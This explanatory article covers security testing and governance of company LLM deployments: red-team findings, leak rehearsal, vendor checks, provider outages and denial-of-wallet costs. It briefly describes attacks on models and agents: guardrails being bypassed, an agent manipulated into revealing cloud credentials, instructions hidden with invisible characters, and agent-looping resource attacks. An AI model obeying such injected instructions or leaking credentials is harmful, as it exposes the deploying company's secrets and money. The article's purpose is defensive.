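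In *Inside the AI security conclave*, Van hamme reports a consensus among researchers at a seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, that language models will always be vulnerable to determined adversaries. Van hamme co-founded a security company and so may have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but test results also support it. When the consulting firm Milliman had the security company DeepKeep attack an agent Milliman had built, the testers almost always got around a well-intentioned guardrail.

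### Recording what the tests find

Ragan and his colleagues maintain Bishop Fox's *LLM Testing Findings Templates* (2023), a free set of forms for reporting security vulnerabilities and possible usability improvements. Each template covers a specific kind of issue. A tester picks one, fills in the details and sends the report to whoever needs it. The license lets companies adapt the templates, and outsiders can propose new ones.

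Bishop Fox created the repository on November 5, 2023. Its latest change was on February 14, 2024, according to a public index that last checked it in November 2024. That version of the templates predates Ragan's interview with Shih and OWASP's list for agents, so a team testing an agent will probably need to write some templates of its own.

A finding is most useful when someone else can turn it into a test. Brian D. writes that because some attacks don't happen the same way twice, Bishop Fox gives clients full transcripts, the surrounding context and an explanation of why the attack worked. The model version and system prompt also belong in the record, so that testers know what to compare the next run with.

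### What Bishop Fox tests now

Bishop Fox's practice has moved toward agents and automation since Ragan's interview. Its current service page, *Security Testing for AI*, divides the work into model, application, agent and infrastructure layers. Testers define the scope, attack each layer and check whether weaknesses combine. In one of the firm's examples, an attacker manipulates a code-running agent into revealing its cloud credentials.

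According to Bishop Fox's data sheet *AI & LLM Security Testing*, the team revisits its test plan after about 10% of the fieldwork, once it knows more about the application. The attacks include instructions hidden with invisible characters and inputs that run up costs. A retest of the client's fixes is optional, though untested fixes may not work.

Bishop Fox is inconsistent about automation. In its undated sales brief, it says machines can't yet replicate conversational manipulation. On its service page, it says jailbreaks over several turns require automation because running them by hand isn't practical, but it leaves people to judge the business impact. The second position fits what PyRIT does and is more believable.

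The firm acknowledges that a test describes a system only on the day it takes place. Its answer is continuous testing, which it also sells. A new document source or agent can indeed invalidate last month's result, but much of the remedy doesn't require a permanent contract. A company that follows Ragan's advice can have outside testers hand over their findings as repeatable cases, rerun those itself after every change, and pay for experts when it needs attacks nobody has thought of yet.

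## Running and governing AI inside an organization

Someone has to rerun repeatable tests and fix what fails. In Ragan and Shih, one of Ragan's priorities for teams on a tight schedule is to define who on the security and data science teams is responsible for what.

Ragan doesn't propose how to divide responsibility for security between teams, and the obvious division leaves a gap. Suppose the wholesaler's security team looks after logins and permissions, and the data science team looks after the model and the document store. A data scientist building the store exports 4,000 contract notes from the customer database to a cloud folder. He makes the folder public so that a contractor can fetch the file, intending to leave it public for only an afternoon, but nobody makes it private again. The database tool still enforces every employee's permissions, but the exported copy has none, and each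 team could reasonably assume that the other is monitoring the folder.

Ragan expected more breaches of this kind. He told Shih that people were moving a lot of data by hand for AI projects, and that data science teams would face increasingly aggressive deadlines. He gave no count of such leaks, and the nearest evidence is indirect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection tops OWASP's 2026 list despite relatively few recorded incidents. That fits his complaint about which risks get attention, but it doesn't show that ordinary leaks are more common, since a company could easily suffer a prompt injection without recording it.

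An AI project also creates copies of data that people forget about. The Center for Internet Security's *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer*, which introduces a set of official guides, warns that prompts, answers, logs and search indexes often contain sensitive information that users never meant to provide, and calls for strict rules on retention and deletion. At the wholesaler, that could mean giving every copy, including the exported file, a named owner and a deletion date.

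### Rehearsing a leak

Ragan recommends incident response plans, tabletop exercises and live exercises to protect data science teams' work with a company's most valuable data. He names these measures without giving details.

An incident response plan sets out who does what after a breach, such as who can close the folder and who informs customers. In a tabletop exercise, those people talk through an invented incident without touching any system. The wholesaler's exercise could begin with an email from a stranger who has downloaded the contract notes. The team has to find out who owns the folder. If the access logs go back only seven days, the team can't tell who else took the file. Deleting the file may not remove its text from the assistant's document store, and a plan written for ordinary breaches would probably overlook that copy.

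In a live exercise, a red team attacks real systems while a blue team, usually the company's own security staff, tries to detect and stop it. The red team might add a fictitious customer to the exported file and then download the file through the open folder. A tabletop exercise takes little more than an afternoon, but people in a meeting may assume that an alarm would go off, while a live exercise tests whether it does.

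### Building or buying

The Moveworks discussion covered the choice between developing AI in-house and buying it. Bishop Fox's summary gives the panel's advice, which is not necessarily Ragan's. Building requires a lot of dedicated staff and money to secure the infrastructure, development and deployment. Buying transfers much of that work to a vendor, which the company has to choose and manage carefully. Two of the three speakers worked for Moveworks, which sells an AI product, so they had some interest in making in-house development look hard.

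The panel named five things to check about a vendor: data handling, access controls, deletion, audit and compliance. The table turns these into example questions and checks for the wholesaler.

| Topic | Question for the vendor | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data handling | Do you train models on our prompts or files, and which other companies receive them? | Read the contract and the list of subcontractors |
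| Access controls | Does the assistant use each employee's own permissions, and which of your staff can read our chats? | Try to open the same file from two test accounts |
| Deletion | When we delete a file, how soon does it leave the search index, the logs and the backups? | Delete a test file, then ask the assistant about it |
| Audit | Can we export every prompt, answer and tool call? | Ask for a sample and trace one answer back to its source |
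| Compliance | Do your certifications cover the AI feature or only your older products? | Read the scope section of the auditor's report |

Most of Ragan's clients build around somebody else's model, so they have to question a vendor as well as secure their own code. The Center for Internet Security distinguishes between models run on an employee's machine, in the company's own cloud and by an outside provider, because the security duties differ radically. It also warns that providers sometimes update models without telling customers. The panel's five topics don't cover this, so the wholesaler should also ask how much notice it will get and whether it can stay on the old version while it reruns its tests.

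### When the provider goes down

Ragan told Shih that availability was one of the biggest things companies overlooked. Security specialists have long counted it as part of their job, along with keeping data confidential and accurate. A company that has replaced its support desk with a chatbot can't help customers while the model is down, whether the cause is an attack or a faulty router.

In July 2024 Ragan said that OpenAI had been available for less than 99% of the previous 90 days. Even at 99% uptime, a service can be down for 7.2 hours in a 30-day month. He advised companies to have a second provider and a switch to activate it, which most had not built.

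In theory, adding a second provider almost eliminates downtime. If each provider is down 1% of the time, their failures are independent and switching is instant, both will be down at the same time for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the month, or about 4 minutes.

In practice, providers' failures are not independent. If even a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, both will be down together for at least 0.1% of the month, or 43 minutes. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, disrupted ChatGPT and reportedly Claude too. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) puts the downtime at about five and a half hours and traces it to a bug in the filter against malicious bots. Cloudflare (2025) said it first suspected a huge denial-of-service attack,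 and organizations could use that confusion as the basis for a good tabletop exercise.

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of September 3, 2026. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at 7:43 Pacific time, and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem that ended by 9:16. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its Memphis data center and apologized to its "impacted compute partners."

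Nobody has confirmed a common cause. But *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic rents a data center from SpaceX, so two rival models can depend on the same data center owner. Customers who all switch at once could also overload the provider that is still working.

OpenAI's reliability has improved since Ragan's remark. For December 2025 to March 2026, OpenAI reported 99.99% uptime for its APIs, the interfaces that developers build on, and 99.91% for ChatGPT. In September 2026 it reported 99.97% for the APIs, or about 13 minutes of outage a month, and 99.26% for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figure is lower than the figure for any of its 16 components, so it presumably counts all the time when at least one of them had a problem. Conversations alone had 99.95% uptime. OpenAI cautions that these are averages and that an individual customer's availability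 may differ.

The case for a second provider is therefore weaker than it was in 2024 for an application that can wait 13 minutes. But averages hide long outages, and some companies can't wait. Assembled's *Your LLM provider will go down, but you don’t have to* describes automatic switching that kept failed requests below 0.001% during an outage of several hours. This is a vendor's account of its own product, though it acknowledges that switching requires more evaluation. A second provider also receives the company's data, so the vendor questions apply to it too. For many chatbots, the most independent backup doesn't use a model at all, such as a link to the written policy or a phone number.

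### When the answer is slow

A slow model can be nearly as useless as an unavailable one. Ragan wants companies to detect slow responses and find out which component is responsible. The cause may be the provider or a security or monitoring layer, and each filter a company adds can make the assistant slower. If the wholesaler's logs record only the total response time, its engineers could spend weeks complaining to the provider about a delay that their own filter causes.

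The Moveworks panel suggested status messages such as "I'm searching our knowledge base," which make waiting more tolerable without shortening it. Salesforce tries to shorten the wait. If a model hasn't answered within a set time, Agentforce sends a second request in parallel, uses whichever answer arrives first and cancels the other. The extra requests presumably add to the cost. An application that copies this method should also make sure that two requests can't both trigger the same refund.

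### Denial of wallet

Ragan called denial of wallet one of the most unexpected and common problems his firm had seen, and put it among the top 15 findings it reports to customers. FINOS's *Availability of Foundational Model*, part of an AI governance framework, lists denial of wallet and provider outages under the same risk. The two are connected because a spending cap can turn a large bill into an outage.

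Suppose the wholesaler opens a public chatbot that costs $0.02 a request, with spending capped at $10,000 a month. A bot sending 10 requests a second costs the wholesaler $0.20 a second and exhausts the cap in about 14 hours. If it starts at six on Friday evening, the chatbot stops working just before eight on Saturday morning and stays down until someone raises the cap or the month ends. Without a cap, the bot would cost about $518,000 in 30 days.

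A smaller cap reduces the loss but makes the outage easier to cause. With a daily cap of $333, the same bot would shut the chatbot down in 28 minutes. Per-user limits work better because they cut off the bot without affecting other users. If each account were limited to 20 requests an hour, an attacker would need 1,800 accounts to send requests at the same rate.

An attacker can also make each request more expensive, so counting requests is not enough. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) cites attacks that made models respond up to 280 times more slowly. Agents are especially exposed, since one request can lead to many model calls. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that keep adding to the text an agent carries from step to step, make its tools return enormous outputs, or cause errors that send it into a loop. If such an attack raised the price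 of a request to $2, a bot could exhaust the $10,000 in the same 14 hours with only six requests a minute, which many rate limits would allow.

Chen and colleagues tested a defense that limits the total number of tokens used across all model calls. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which providers usually charge. The defense contained the attacks while ordinary tasks still worked, provided that the software enforcing the limit was trustworthy.

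Ragan calls for "anti-automation controls" but doesn't list any. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* recommends rate limits, quotas, monitoring, loop blocking and manual approval of expensive actions. The table adds a few other common controls and includes estimates of the burden each would place on legitimate users.

| Control | Effect on an attacker | Cost to legitimate users |
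|---|---|---|
| Required login | Has to create or steal accounts | People with a quick question may give up |
| Bot check, such as a picture puzzle | Needs better software or paid helpers | Some people fail it, especially those with poor eyesight |
| Request limit per user or network address | Has to spread the traffic out | Colleagues who share an office address can block one another |
| Token limit per task | Can't make one request very expensive | A long but genuine task stops halfway |
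| Manual approval of expensive actions | Can't trigger them unattended | People wait for an answer |
| Spending alert | Has less time before staff respond | None, but someone has to be on call |
| Total spending cap | Can't increase the bill further | Everyone loses the service |

The alert is the best value. If the chatbot normally receives 500 requests an hour, those requests cost $10 an hour, while the bot's cost $720. An alert set at $50 in an hour would go off after about four minutes of the bot's traffic. Ragan warns that without an alert, a company may first learn of the attack from its bill.

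### Finding out what is in use

All of this assumes that the company knows which AI systems it has. Ragan's interview barely touches on that, but his firm, Bishop Fox, addressed it in February 2026. *AI & Security Risks*, the firm's summary of a panel, recommends starting with an inventory, then applying least privilege, and defining guardrails before expanding. Ragan was not on the panel, according to Bishop Fox's speaker list. The advice is best read as the firm's later position, although only one speaker, its chief information security officer Christie Terrill, works there.

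Kris Kimmerle, who runs AI governance at the property software company RealPage, argued for the inventory: "You can't govern what you don't know exists." Teams at RealPage document each proposed use of AI, including its purpose, data sources, risks and planned controls.

That process can record only what people submit, so it will miss "shadow AI", the tools employees use without approval, unless someone also looks for them in expense claims and network logs. Even those may not reveal a free model running on an employee's laptop. Bishop Fox calls shadow AI a daily challenge for leaders but gives no figures on how common it is or how many companies have the controls it recommends.

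Kimmerle would measure risk partly by how many AI systems a company uses and how many it has reviewed, but the ratio can mislead. If the wholesaler has reviewed eight of the 10 tools it knows about, its coverage is 80%. If a search of expense claims then reveals 10 more, coverage falls to 40%, even though the company now understands its risks better. A manager whose bonus depends on the percentage therefore has a reason not to search for unreviewed tools.

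Terrill warned that teams will find ways around governance they see as purely restrictive. She also said reviews become much harder to manage when people across a whole company are experimenting, and that automating parts of them was still a work in progress. A short form for tools that never see customer data would ease both problems, since it would leave reviewers more time for systems like the wholesaler's assistant.

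Terrill advises setting guardrails before expansion because adding them later is much harder. If the wholesaler tries its assistant with 10 salespeople and one shared database account, it can switch to individual permissions in a week, inconveniencing only those 10 people. Once 300 employees routinely rely on answers they were never entitled to see, they will mistake the same change for a fault, and their managers will ask for exceptions.
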